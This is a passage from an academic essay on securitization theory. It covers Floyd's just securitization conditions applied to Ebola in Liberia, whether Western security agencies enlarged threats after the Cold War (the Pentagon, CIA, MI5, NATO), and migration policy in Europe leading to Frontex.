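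But the reply about normal politics has a weakness. If "normal" means only what came before the emergency, the theory can be used to judge what an emergency adds to a society's troubles but not how bad they already were. In Mississippi, it could be used to assess the harm of calling out the troops, but not the harm of the poll tax. Howell and Richter-Montpetit were right that a theory like this can make the violence of everyday politics hard to see, although that doesn't show that the theory is founded on racism. Fifteen years earlier, Aradau had asked what kind of politics should follow an emergency, without accusing anyone of racism.

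Coleman (2021) argues in *Racism! What do you mean?* that Howell and Richter-Montpetit underestimated how deeply colonialism and racism reach into security studies. In Coleman's view, unstated colonial and racist assumptions stop scholars from understanding how racial violence works as a system. If so, dropping one theory would not help much. The claim is hard to test in general, but as a modest start, before researchers ask which rules an emergency broke, they could find out who wrote those rules and whom the rules already allowed officials to harm.

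## Defenders of security politics: when it can be justified

Holding back from emergency measures can do harm, though critics of security politics mostly focus on the harm the measures themselves do. The harm from delay is harder to see because no one officially orders a delay. If an infection doubles every three weeks, for example, cases will quadruple while a parliament debates for six weeks, even if the debate is sensible.

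Floyd considers a general preference for desecuritization impractical when threats are real. In *Symposium introduction*, which opens an exchange with four critics, Floyd points out that emergency measures seem permissible at least sometimes, for example against a very deadly infectious disease. Yet security scholars had no systematic way to tell justified cases from unjustified ones. One of the critics, the criminologist Ian Loader, agrees that this was a gap. He compares the field to the study of moral panics, where sociologists usually assume the public overreacted without saying what a reasonable reaction would have been. He calls this "critique by insinuation".

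### Floyd's conditions

Floyd answers with "just securitization theory", which she set out in her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. She modelled it on just war theory, a centuries-old tradition of argument about when a state may go to war, how it may fight, and what it owes people afterwards. She uses "securitization" here to mean measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm or violence involved. Her 2016 test also counted ordinary measures, but she chose the narrower meaning because the most harmful measures are the hardest to justify. Floyd admits that her position across her writings is "somewhat disorderly".

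| Stage | Condition | What Floyd requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real danger is likely enough to destroy people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species, or to change its essential character |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing under threat serves basic human needs, and a political or social order also respects the needs of outsiders |
| Starting | Right intention | The actor sincerely means to protect what it says it is protecting |
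| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, counting only the good of removing the threat |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitization is more likely to work than less harmful options |
| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures are likely to work, do as little harm as possible, and hurt the referent object less than giving up would |
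| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect certain human rights |
| Ending | Timing | The actor stops once the threat is gone, or at once if the securitization was unjust |
| Ending | Action | The actor ends the measures and the security language, ideally with a public announcement |
| Ending | Long-term aim | The actor repairs damage so that the issue does not flare up again |

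An actor that meets the starting conditions may securitize but doesn't have to, whereas ending securitization is a duty. Under the just referent condition, a regime that starves its own people can't justify emergency measures to save itself, even if rebels really are about to overthrow it. People qualify for protection for their own sake, while a lake does so only because enough people need it.

The success condition is looser than it sounds. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected that it would condemn the slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which had no realistic hope of winning. Floyd replied that the condition is comparative, so a desperate revolt can meet it if the alternatives are worse. That is humane towards slaves, but a government with an army could use the same reasoning to defend a measure with a 2% chance of working. Proportionality would then be almost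 the only condition stopping that government from doing serious harm for a very small chance of success.

Floyd doesn't require the actor to have legitimate authority or the public to consent, though many readers would expect both conditions. She leaves out authority because she wants the theory to cover groups other than states. She thinks the conditions on referent objects and intentions already rule out leaders who securitize for their own benefit.

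### Ebola in Liberia

Ebola reached Liberia in March 2014. On 6 August President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf declared a state of emergency, saying that the survival of the state required extraordinary measures. Two weeks later soldiers and police sealed tens of thousands of people inside West Point, a crowded slum in the capital. Residents protested, soldiers opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara, died of his wounds. Sirleaf lifted the quarantine after ten days.

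The threat was real. Ebola killed around half of the people it infected, and about 4,800 Liberians died in the epidemic. People facing a deadly disease are also the easiest referent object to justify protecting.

Sirleaf's intentions are harder to judge, because the condition concerns her state of mind, which outsiders can only guess at. She postponed the Senate elections due that October. In December, after the emergency had ended, she banned mass rallies in the capital, where her son was a candidate. She may have been entirely sincere, since crowds could spread the disease, and her son lost anyway.

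Judging the emergency as a whole also gives a different answer from judging each measure. The West Point quarantine shut healthy people in with sick ones and probably made residents less willing to cooperate with health workers, so it almost certainly fails the necessity condition. The government also ordered the cremation of Ebola victims in the capital, against the wishes of many families. This was a serious intrusion, but the case for its necessity is much stronger because the bodies were highly infectious and traditional funerals were spreading the disease. Even so, some families hid their dead to avoid cremation.

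It is hard to tell whether the emergency worked better than ordinary measures would have. Cases began to fall in the autumn, but new treatment centres, safer burials and people's own precautions all came at about the same time. If researchers can't separate these effects years later, Sirleaf could hardly have done so in August. Floyd's conditions can't show whether the emergency worked better, but they are still useful because they let someone defend the emergency and condemn the quarantine without contradiction.

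### Can a threat be objectively real?

Unlike the Copenhagen School, Floyd makes the reality of a threat part of her theory. She accepts that people construct security issues, but she thinks only some of those issues refer to real dangers. In her view, only a real danger can justify breaking important rules.

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd (2024) uses "objective" to mean supported by the available evidence. Nobody can know all the facts in advance, and governments already plan roads and other infrastructure from population forecasts that may turn out wrong. But officials are to blame if their evidence falls well short of the facts.

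In a thesis at Central European University, Rataj objects that this underestimates how uncertain threats are. No test can establish a neighbouring state's intentions the way a blood test can detect Ebola. States often face a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look to another like plans for an attack. The case for invading Iraq in 2003 involved the same uncertainty, and the people best placed to check the intelligence worked for the governments using it. This is a good reason to distrust officials who say they have found an objective threat, but it doesn't show that no such threats exist. A country that wrongly dismissed a real one would still be exposed to it.

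The word "existential" causes more trouble. Floyd counts threats to a thing's essential character, so a liberal democracy faces an existential threat if a domestic movement is about to turn it into a dictatorship. That seems fair. But in one of her invented cases, a sudden arrival of migrants threatens several poor countries with the collapse of their welfare systems and the loss of "social and political cohesion". Officials can measure strain on a welfare system by counting things like hospital beds, while citizens disagree about how much cohesion their country can lose before it loses its essential character. Calling one answer objective would mean taking a side in that disagreement.

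Floyd limits what a government may do even if it is right about such a threat. She permits lethal force only against lethal threats, so she rejects its authorization at the US border in 2018, when a caravan of Central American migrants was approaching.

### From permission to duty

If some emergency measures are permissible, a government might also do wrong by refusing to take them. Floyd argues that securitization becomes a duty when it meets the conditions for starting and is a last resort, meaning the actor has tried less harmful options and they have failed. She calls this combination "must cause".

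One of Floyd's examples is a drought in an invented city of 500,000 people, similar to the prime minister's water shortage. The prime minister may ask for her decree once the evidence suggests that it has the best chance of saving the capital. She must ask for it only if she has already tried steps such as repairing pipes and urging people to save water, and the reservoir is still falling too fast. She can try several steps at once, and should give them long enough to show whether they work, but not so long that people suffer needlessly. Floyd thinks a government could judge its measures against an outbreak of dengue fever within days or weeks, while measures against climate change might need a year or more. A government doesn't have to try diplomacy first if missiles are already in the air.

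The philosopher Kieran Oberman denies that this gap between permission and duty exists. He holds that a state must fight a war if the war is just and the burden of fighting it is reasonable. By that reasoning, if Liberia's president Sirleaf had good evidence in June that emergency powers would save more lives than health campaigns, she should have used them then. Floyd would let Sirleaf wait, partly because Floyd sees moral value in actors having a choice.

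That argument works better for a person deciding whether to risk her own life than for a president whose choice puts other people at risk. Floyd's practical reasons are stronger. Emergency measures often infringe rights that the state also has a duty to protect, and ordinary measures may solve enough of the problem to make emergency ones unnecessary. Floyd also rules out doing nothing in the meantime.

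In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, Floyd (2024) calls a state's duty to securitize "overriding" when it protects people inside its territory, whereas a heavy burden can cancel its duty to foreigners. If nobody else can protect people, her book *The Duty to Secure* (2024) gives the task to the UN Security Council, even when nobody intends the threat. The Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security in September 2014, about six months after the disease had reached Liberia.

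### Parliaments in an emergency

In his contribution to the symposium, Paul Roe argues that the case against securitization as bad for democracy is much weaker if parliament helps to write the emergency laws. He had argued earlier, in *Is securitization a negative concept?*, that fast-tracked legislation can belong to extraordinary politics. On this view, a measure can be urgent and exceptional while elected members still debate it and supervise its use.

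Liberia's experience supports his argument. In October 2014, while Ebola was still spreading, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf asked for further powers to restrict movement and take private property, but the House of Representatives refused.

But a vote is a poor safeguard if the government controls the result. In *Parliamentary Rules, Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that promotes democracy, found that governments in El Salvador, Hungary and Poland came to rely heavily on fast-track procedures. They passed sweeping reforms and even constitutional amendments in days, often without real urgency. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament, where Viktor Orbán's party and its allies held two-thirds of the seats, voted to let his government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. Roe's defence therefore depends on a parliament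 that might reject what the government proposes.

Roe also thinks that Floyd ties security too closely to harm. He gives the example of a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can arrest the burglars, homeowners can buy alarms, or the city can open youth centres that help the young people find work. All three make people safer, but the youth centres don't harm anyone, so defending them doesn't require a theory of justified harm.

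### Security as freedom

The youth centre is close to what the Aberystwyth School (also called the Welsh School) means by security. Its main figures, Ken Booth and Richard Wyn Jones, drew on Marxist critical theory and argued that security means emancipation, or freeing people from what constrains their lives. *Towards a Critical Securitization Theory* (Diskaya, 2013) explains Booth's phrase "survival-plus". A person who finds just enough food each day is surviving, but she is secure only if she is free enough from danger to make choices about her life. Booth and Wyn Jones regard the state as one of the main causes of insecurity, since over the past century governments killed far more of their own people than foreign armies did.

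Nunes (2012), in *Reclaiming the political*, replies that critics such as Aradau, who want to keep emancipation separate from security, make the same mistake they criticize in others. They treat security's link with exclusion as permanent, although people created it and could change it. They also risk ignoring people with good reason to want more security, such as residents of a slum with no clinic.

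In Liberia's case, the Aberystwyth approach is most useful for examining the years before the outbreak, when the country had roughly 50 doctors for more than four million people and was badly exposed to any epidemic. That shortage may have mattered more than anything Sirleaf did in August. But the approach is much less helpful once the disease is spreading. Booth held that people can't gain true security by depriving others of it, and even a well-run quarantine takes away some people's freedom to protect everyone else. Browning and McDonald argue that neither the Aberystwyth nor the Copenhagen School has a convincing account of the ethics of security. Floyd offers one for emergencies, though she says much less about how to prevent them.

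### Officials as judges in their own case

The people who want emergency powers are also the ones who decide whether they have met Floyd's conditions. A prime minister who wants to close the courts could easily find an adviser to argue that she meets every one. Loader adds that officials often deny they are securitizing anything, and that in a crisis they may refuse to spend time on moral questions.

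Floyd replies that there is often more time than this suggests. In Britain in 2020, the lockdown became law a fortnight after Boris Johnson first told people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home. She also points out that although governments abuse just war theory, they usually feel obliged to justify their wars in its terms, which gives critics a way to hold them to account. She hopes journalists and the public can use her conditions the same way.

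In 2016 the official British inquiry into the Iraq war, led by John Chilcot, concluded that the invasion had not been a last resort. Last resort is a condition of just war theory, but the inquiry reached this finding 13 years after the invasion. Moral conditions like Floyd's probably don't enable many leaders to securitize issues, because leaders have always found excuses without them. The conditions are more useful to critics than to the officials they are supposed to guide, and they would restrain officials more if someone independent applied them. Floyd has suggested that courts might one day enforce such principles. For disputes about whether securitization has become a duty, she proposes that the government publicly weigh the reasons as a "reasonable person" would, but that still leaves the judgement to the government. Leaving out public consent makes this problem worse, because a leader's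 sincerity is a weak check on what that leader does.

The legal scholar Fiona de Londras points out that the theory covers only exceptional measures, a limit that better judges would not remove. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. The changes were permanent, and the Council has since added counter-terrorism offices whose temporary mandates it always renews. Most of this falls outside the theory's tests, including the duty to stop. Floyd concedes the point. She suggests that one way out might be to turn the security institutions towards some other real threat, though she doubts that this would be morally justifiable. The institutions would also keep their staff and budgets, and would still need threats to work on.

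## Do agencies enlarge threats to keep their mandates? The decade after the Cold War

Western security agencies had spent forty years preparing for a conflict with the Soviet Union when, between 1989 and 1991, the Berlin Wall fell, the Warsaw Pact broke up and the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The agencies still had their staff and buildings. If institutions enlarge threats to keep themselves going, this should be easier to see in the 1990s than in most decades.

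In late 1989 *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, published a special issue called "Nonmilitary Aspects of Strategy", with articles on the economy, the environment, migration and drugs. Wæver read this as a search for new security problems to replace the old ones. Earlier in the 1980s, defence establishments had distrusted such subjects, because anyone who counted pollution as a threat could then ask why the military got nearly all the money. After 1989 the same subjects helped those establishments stay relevant and gave their analysts work.

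A journal's contents show what analysts found interesting, which may differ from what agencies wanted. The wideners had also been promoting these ideas for years.

Andreas and Price (2001), in *From War Fighting to Crime Fighting*, argue that after the Cold War most advanced states came to define their security less as deterring invasions and more as deterring lawbreakers. In the United States, officials more often described crime as a security matter, police took over military technology, the work of spies and detectives overlapped more, and soldiers went on policing missions. Andreas and Price call this both a militarization of policing and "a domestication of soldiering". It looks much like Bigo's account of police and armies taking on each other's work, but it doesn't show who wanted the change.

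### Three explanations and three claims

The agencies may have wanted the new missions. If so, they should have asked for them before politicians offered them, and most eagerly when their budgets were in danger. Or politicians may have imposed the missions, in which case the laws and speeches should come first and the agencies should comply slowly. Or the dangers themselves may have changed, in which case bombings or drug deaths should rise before any agency's mandate expands. All three explanations can be partly true of one case, so the order of events matters a good deal.

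People who say that security agencies "need enemies" also tend to treat three claims as one. Suppose a new pipeline ends the prime minister's water shortage. The water inspectorate may survive by testing wells for pollution instead. It may also end up with more inspectors than it had during the drought, or make the public afraid of polluted wells. But it could easily survive without growing or frightening the public.

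| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies survive the loss of their main threat by finding new ones | They take on new missions, and governments cite those missions when deciding to keep them | Governments close them, or keep them for other reasons |
| Agencies grow by finding new threats | Staff and budgets rise after the old threat has gone | Staff and budgets fall |
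| Agencies cause the public's sense of threat | Public worry rises after the agencies' warnings, without a matching change in events | Worry comes first, or follows politicians and events |

### The Pentagon and the war on drugs

The US military's drug mission is a common example of an agency seeking a new role. Reason's *Rumors of War* (2010), an opinion piece written soon after the American invasion of Panama in December 1989, says that the Pentagon at first did not want to fight drug traffickers, but asked for a larger role a few days after Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said he would scale back military spending. The article asserts that the timing was no coincidence.

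*From the Cold War to the Drug War* (Massing, 1990) describes other signs. In December 1989, Admiral William Crowe, who had just retired as America's most senior officer, published an article listing terrorism, drug trafficking and regional rivalries among the reasons the country still had interests to protect. While Cheney was announcing cuts, the military's Southern Command, which covers Latin America, was preparing to do more there. American military aid to Colombia, Peru and Bolivia was due to rise from $3 million in 1988 to $170 million in 1990.

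But Congress started the mission, and did so earlier than this account implies. When conservative Republicans first proposed using the military against drug smugglers on the southern border, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the idea "absurd", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Urban Blood Baths Spur Plan for Pentagon War on Drugs*. In May 1988 the House of Representatives voted 385 to 23 to require the military to substantially halt drug trafficking across the border within 45 days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that this would take about half of the army's active infantry battalions, three times as many airborne radar planes as the country had, and about 50 more cruisers and destroyers than were afloat. Officers also worried that the public would blame them for losing.

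An agency that wanted the job would probably not have answered that way. The claim that drugs threatened national security more than the Soviets did came from Pete Wilson, a Republican senator, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that month.

Congress settled on a more modest law in September 1988, which made the Pentagon the lead agency for detecting and monitoring drug shipments by air and sea. Until then, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government spending for Congress, the Pentagon had treated such help as secondary to its national security mission. James Webb, who had recently resigned as secretary of the navy, complained in *Don't Call On The Guard* (1989) that Congress had acted "more in frustration than through strategic logic".

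On 18 September 1989 Cheney issued guidance that called countering drugs a "high priority national security mission" of his department (SourceWatch, *Department of Defense letter of September 1989*). President George H. W. Bush had given a televised speech about drugs two weeks earlier, and the Berlin Wall was still standing. The collapse of communism can't explain a law from the year before, though it may well explain why the Pentagon became keener on the mission that winter.

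Kraska (1997) reports in *Military as Drug Police* that the Joint Chiefs recommended a military campaign against drug production in Latin America during the "drug war fever" of 1985–86. So the officers were less united in their reluctance than the 1988 estimates suggest. But the Joint Chiefs made that recommendation when they still had a Soviet enemy and did not need a new one.

The Pentagon is also too large to have one interest, and a new threat can be very useful to one command but unwelcome to the rest. In November 1997 Barry McCaffrey, the White House official in charge of drug policy, refused to approve the defence budget unless it included another $141 million for fighting drugs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight*, the Pentagon resisted and wanted to hold this spending at $809 million. Its spokesman said that intercepting smugglers in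 the Caribbean had "no clear defense role". The extra money would have come out of other military programmes, so the Pentagon as a whole had nothing to gain. McCaffrey was a retired general who had run Southern Command, where drugs were a large part of the work.

Whether the drug threat had grown depends on the measure. Federal surveys found that the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past month fell by half between 1985 and 1988, while the number using it every week rose by about a third. Crack cocaine had also led to many killings in some cities. Congress was responding to a real problem, but no sudden change in 1989 explains the military's new role.

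### The CIA and economic secrets

The Central Intelligence Agency had also disliked drug work. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a 1975 audit had found many CIA officers in Latin America refusing to cooperate with American drug agents, whose operations risked exposing CIA sources. By 1990, Massing reports, the agency had a Counter Narcotics Center with about 100 people.

Economic intelligence looked more promising, partly because Americans were worried about competition from Japan. In 1991 Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that economic strength was now a vital part of national security and that the United States should be willing to steal economic secrets. That November President Bush ordered a review of what the government would need from its intelligence agencies up to 2005. Robert Gates, the new CIA director, reported the following spring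 that about 40% of the requests were economic.

The requests from other departments are only limited evidence of demand from politicians, because Gates had an obvious interest in reporting a high figure and a department offered free intelligence on trade talks is unlikely to refuse it. Gates's refusal of the largest expansion on offer is better evidence that the agencies were not simply seeking more work. He said that American agencies would not spy for private companies, and quoted an officer who was prepared to die for his country but not for a company.

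The CIA did need to defend itself. In 1991 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to abolish it and give its work to the State Department. Two years later James Woolsey, the nominee for director, told senators that the country had slain a dragon but now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. This was a useful argument for an agency that wanted to keep its budget. It could also have been true, and senators had no easy way to check how many threats there were.

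### MI5 moves from spies to bombers and gangs

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, fits the agency-led explanation better. *Since the Cold War*, Andrew's short history on MI5's website, quotes the service telling the Home Secretary that between 1989 and 1991 the threat from subversion "reached a new low" and the espionage threat from some countries, though not from Russia, "all but disappeared". If MI5 had simply been inflating threats, it would hardly have told its own minister that its traditional work was vanishing, but it now had people to spare.

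MI5 wanted to take the lead in gathering intelligence on Irish republican terrorism in Britain from the Special Branch of London's police, which had held it since 1883. Jenkins (1992), in *Security Service Wins Battle Against Police*, describes a "semi-public row" that lasted for weeks. The police pointed out that MI5 had no power of arrest and little experience of preparing evidence for a court. MI5 replied that the police were ineffective at catching terrorists. In February, a senior police officer had predicted, "If they get terrorism, drugs will be next," according to Jenkins's *Security Service Tries to Expand Its Role* (1992).

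On 8 May 1992, the British government gave MI5 the lead role against terrorism, which the police had held until then. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, called the police's lead an accident of history and said that MI5 could now put more resources into the work. Barry Sheerman, speaking for the opposition, said that a former head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had reviewed the question in 1990 and 1991 and had advised both times against giving MI5 more than a limited, subordinate role. When another MP asked whether the police had agreed willingly, Clarke said that he had held discussions with them.

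The threat was real. Andrew writes that between 1977 and 1989 the Provisional IRA never attacked in Britain on more than four days in a year. It attacked on 19 days in 1990 and on 47 in 1992, and in February 1991 it fired a mortar bomb into the garden of 10 Downing Street during a cabinet meeting. These attacks explain why the government wanted better intelligence, but not why the work should move from one agency to another. Andrew says it moved because MI5 had done well against the IRA on the continent. He may be right, but MI5 would not have had so many officers free if the Cold War had not ended.

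The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, which left MI5 with spare officers again. In May 1995 Clarke's successor, Michael Howard, said in a written answer in Hansard (1995) that he had no plans to change MI5's statutory functions, although he would consider a role against serious crime if resources became available. In October the prime minister, John Major, announced such a role at his party's conference. Chris Mullin, a Labour MP, put the agency-led explanation most directly in the second-reading debate in Hansard (1996), suggesting that MI5 was "running out of threats" and that the government was inventing a new one to save it from spending cuts. Howard replied that there were still far too many threats, but that if MI5 did have spare resources, the country should use them against organized crime.

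Mullin and Howard disagreed less than it seemed, since both linked MI5's new role to the end of its old work. Mullin thought the spare officers should go, while Howard wanted to find them something to do. Bevins (1998) reported in *Cash cuts mean 007 gets his P45* that MI5 had successfully lobbied ministers for the role. Ministers also had their own reasons, since their party was well behind in the polls and could benefit from a tough announcement on crime.

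Parliament limited MI5's new role in fighting serious crime. MPs worried that MI5 would choose its own criminal targets, and the bill's wording changed before it passed. UK Parliament's *Security Service Act 1996* (1996) lets MI5 do this work only "in support of the activities of police forces and other law enforcement agencies". The role stayed small, and in the first year and a half MI5 took on 24 requests from the police and customs. It stopped working on serious crime in 2006, when a new national agency took over and Islamist terrorism was keeping MI5 busy. MI5 seems to have wanted enough work without much minding where it came from.

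### How NATO outlived the Warsaw Pact

NATO lost its adversary more completely than any of these agencies did. In November 1991 its members adopted a new strategic concept, the document that sets out what the alliance is for. They judged that the threat of a full-scale surprise attack on all of NATO's European fronts had effectively gone, and that the alliance now faced risks that were "multi-faceted in nature and multi-directional", such as ethnic rivalries, territorial disputes, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism. In the next concept, adopted in April 1999, they added organized crime and the uncontrolled movement of large numbers of people, and made crisis management beyond their own territory a regular NATO task. The alliance was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo at the time, and had just admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

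These lists closely resemble the one in *Survival*, which may make a reader suspicious. Many scholars had expected NATO to fade away. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the view that alliances exist to balance power, wrote in 1993 that NATO would not end immediately but had only years left. He later argued that it had lasted because it helped the United States keep its influence over Europe. Others, such as Celeste Wallander, thought that members kept NATO because they could adapt its assets, including joint planning and a common command, to new problems more easily than they could build something new. Another group attributed NATO's survival to shared democratic values.

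None of these explanations requires officials to scheme. NATO's staff can draft a strategic concept, but every member government has to agree to it. New members also wanted to join because they feared Russia, and they had not learned that fear from NATO.

Wæver wrote that after the surprises of 1989, people in Europe came to believe that they should not close any institution, even one that no longer seemed necessary, because nobody could rule anything out. This also helps to explain why governments kept existing institutions, as a kind of insurance that doesn't require a specific enemy. Some institutions closed anyway. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, went from around 90,000 employees in 1989 to none a year later. Both had as much reason as NATO or MI5 to look for new threats. They disappeared because the governments behind them did, which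 suggests that an agency's survival depends more on political support than on its skill at finding enemies.

### The agencies that shrank

If finding new threats made agencies grow, the 1990s should have been good years for them.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US active-duty troops | About 2.1 million (1989) | About 1.4 million (1999) |
| US defence spending as a share of the economy | About 5.5% (1989) | About 3% (1999) |
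| Staff of Britain's three intelligence agencies | 11,110 (1992–93) | 8,448 (1998) |
| Budget of the same agencies, not adjusted for inflation | £855.1 million (1994–95) | £693.7 million (1998–99) |

George Tenet, a later CIA director, told Congress in 2002 that American intelligence had lost nearly one in four of its positions during the 1990s. Bevins's figures for Britain show almost exactly the same loss. The British budget figures, from the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 1997-98* (1998), overstate the fall somewhat, because the earlier years include the cost of moving into new headquarters and a later accounting change removed about £15 million. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that the agencies got whatever they wanted by warning of threats.

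Defenders of the agency-led explanation can answer that the cuts would have been deeper without the new missions. The main enemy had vanished, yet the United States still spent several times as much on defence as any other country. Bevins thought the crime role had "staunched the cuts" at MI5. This is plausible, but the published budgets can't confirm it because they cover all three agencies together. The Treasury's files would settle the question if officials recorded how many posts they spared and why.

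The military's drug mission grew while the military as a whole shrank. The Pentagon reported spending $389 million on helping drug enforcement in 1987, according to GAO's *Drug Law Enforcement*. Congress then provided nearly $2 billion for the three years from 1989 to 1991. GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) found that the military's surveillance had made a "negligible contribution" and advised Congress to consider cutting at least $72 million. Critics of self-serving bureaucracies would expect roughly this pattern, except that the Pentagon hadn't asked for the job. The Pentagon wanted to hold its drug spending in 1997 at $809 million, only about 0.3% of its budget and far too little to maintain an army designed to fight the Soviet Union.

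The 1998 report of the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British parliamentarians who oversee the agencies, notes that critics will accuse the agencies of having "simply invented new threats to justify their existence". It answers that the threats are "real enough", and lists Iraq, the wars in Yugoslavia, drugs, weapons proliferation, terrorism and computer hackers. The committee had access to secrets that the critics lacked, but the prime minister appointed its members, and its chairman, Tom King, was a former defence secretary. Its answer also overlooks that an agency with idle staff had a reason to claim real threats, such as drug gangs, as its business.

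### Where the public's fear came from

The claim that agencies cause public fear is the most serious of the three and has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have run the before-and-after surveys needed to test it properly for the missions of the 1990s.

In September 1989, just after President Bush's televised speech about drugs, 64% of Americans polled by *The New York Times* and CBS News said drugs were the country's most important problem. By August 1990 the figure was about 10%. The sociologist Katherine Beckett later compared such polls with other records from the 1980s and found that public concern followed what politicians and the media were saying about drugs more closely than the level of drug use.

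So the public was not just reacting to drugs, which supports the idea that someone was creating the alarm. But elected politicians and journalists were mostly the ones creating it. The Pentagon had spent much of 1988 telling Congress that using the military against drugs was impractical. Police and drug agents may have supplied the politicians' figures, as Bigo would suspect, and the polls can't rule that out.

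The timing suggests that a security mission can continue without a frightened public. Public concern collapsed within a year, but the Pentagon's spending on drug detection kept rising, and by 1993 it was about 300% higher than in 1989. Congress had written the job into law, officers had their orders, and surveillance flights over the Caribbean continued.

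## Speeches or routines? Migration in Europe and the growth of Frontex

The drug flights over the Caribbean suggest that routines can keep a security policy going without speeches, but not that routines can start one, since Congress had ordered the flights. Migration in Europe is a better test because scholars have studied it for longer than almost any other case, and the laws, budgets and staff numbers of Frontex, the European Union's border agency, show when its powers grew.

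If the Copenhagen School is right, new powers should come soon after leaders tell the public that migration is an existential threat, and those powers should break existing rules. If the Paris School is right, officials should treat migrants as a danger before leaders say much about it, and their powers should grow even in years when leaders are not raising alarm. Governments may instead be responding to how many people arrive.

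### How asylum joined terrorism on one list

In 1976 the interior ministers of the European Community's nine members began meeting to discuss terrorism. Their forum, the Trevi group, met in private and outside the Community's institutions, so the European Parliament had no say in it. In 1985 the ministers added organized crime and drugs to its work, and in 1986 they set up a separate group on immigration.

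By then five countries, including France and West Germany, had agreed at Schengen in Luxembourg to stop checking people at the borders between them. In June 1990 they signed a convention on how to do this, which covered police cooperation, drugs, guns, visas and asylum. It also created a database in which police could look up wanted criminals, stolen cars and foreigners whom a member state wanted to keep out. In the same month most Community governments signed the Dublin Convention, which set rules for which of them had to handle an asylum claim. In 1992 the Maastricht Treaty put asylum, immigration, drugs, fraud and police work against terrorism on one list of common concerns, which became known as the Third Pillar.

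In *The European Union and the Securitization of Migration*, Huysmans (2000) argued that these agreements made European integration part of the process that turned migration into a security issue. He interpreted the agreements alongside earlier research on immigration politics, but did not count speeches or compare countries in a controlled way. His article is therefore better at showing that governments had grouped migration with crime than at showing who wanted this and why.

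Huysmans also saw a role for people other than officials. In his account, police and customs services joined political parties and social movements in debating who legitimately belongs in western Europe. Some of those parties and movements portrayed immigrants as a challenge to national identity and the welfare state.

Some politicians had spoken about migration early. In January 1978 Margaret Thatcher, then leader of the British opposition, said in a television interview that people were afraid of being "swamped" by a different culture. That was a claim about identity and had little to do with terrorism or drugs. Ten years later, in a speech in Bruges, she defended border checks as a way to "stop the movement of drugs, of terrorists and of illegal immigrants". She was linking the three subjects in the way Bigo describes as a security continuum, but the Trevi ministers and their officials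 had already been working on all three for two years.

The specific link between migration, crime and terrorism seems to have appeared in official cooperation before it became common in speeches, as the Paris School would expect. But the Trevi ministers were politicians, and they met in private, so the public record doesn't show whether the police persuaded them or they instructed the police.

### The attacks that changed less than expected

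Nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EU's justice and interior ministers held an emergency meeting and, among other things, asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to examine how the duty to protect refugees fitted with the need for internal security. Readers of the Copenhagen School would have expected a securitizing move to follow.

According to *The use and effectiveness of migration controls as a counter terrorism instrument*, scholars have mostly argued that security concerns led European governments to strengthen border controls and tighten asylum policy, which made it harder for asylum seekers to get protection. Boswell (2007) rejected this view in *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*. Boswell looked separately at what politicians said about migration and what governments did to control it, and found both "surprisingly unaffected by the terrorism threat".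 The article relies on interpreting policy debates and measures, so it can't show exactly how much either changed.

In practice, Boswell argued, migration control mostly influenced counterterrorism rather than the reverse. People fighting terrorism became interested in the data that migration control produced, but governments didn't remake migration control to fight terrorism. Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database that the police later gained access to, fits this description well.

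Politicians may have had several reasons for this restraint. The September 11 hijackers had entered the United States on visas, and three of the four men who bombed London in July 2005 were British-born, so a stricter asylum system would have stopped none of them. Several European governments also wanted more foreign workers at the time. And a minister who told voters that immigration control was a defence against terrorism would have had to explain why it failed after the next attack.

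The Copenhagen School never claimed that every shock leads to securitization, so this result is consistent with its theory. In its terms, the case can be described as a half-hearted move that leaders then dropped. But the theory does little to explain the more interesting question of why they dropped it.

The result is a bigger problem for Bigo's theory. If security professionals compete by enlarging threats, the months after September 2001 were probably their best opportunity, yet the agencies that dealt with migration made little use of it. Boswell concluded that the theory needs to account better for the different things organizations want. An immigration office that takes responsibility for terrorism may gain some money, but it will also be blamed for an attack. American officers had the same worry when Congress told them to seal the border against drugs.

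A follower of Bigo could reply that the attacks changed little because governments had already made the link in the 1980s. In his later book, Huysmans argued that security policies do not "appear out of the blue" but continue what came before. If asylum and terrorism had shared a treaty article since 1992, governments had less left to do in 2001. This reply is plausible, but it lets the theory explain both a big change after the attacks and no change.

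### An agency built to analyse risk

After the attacks, some governments took up the idea of a European corps of border guards. Italy led a feasibility study, and in May 2002 the Commission supported the idea in general terms. Britain and several other countries disliked it because guarding borders is one of a state's central functions. In November 2003 the Commission proposed a much smaller agency, which governments adopted in October 2004. Its nickname, Frontex, comes from the French for "external borders". It opened in Warsaw in 2005 with about €6 million and a few dozen staff, and it had no border guards, ships or planes.

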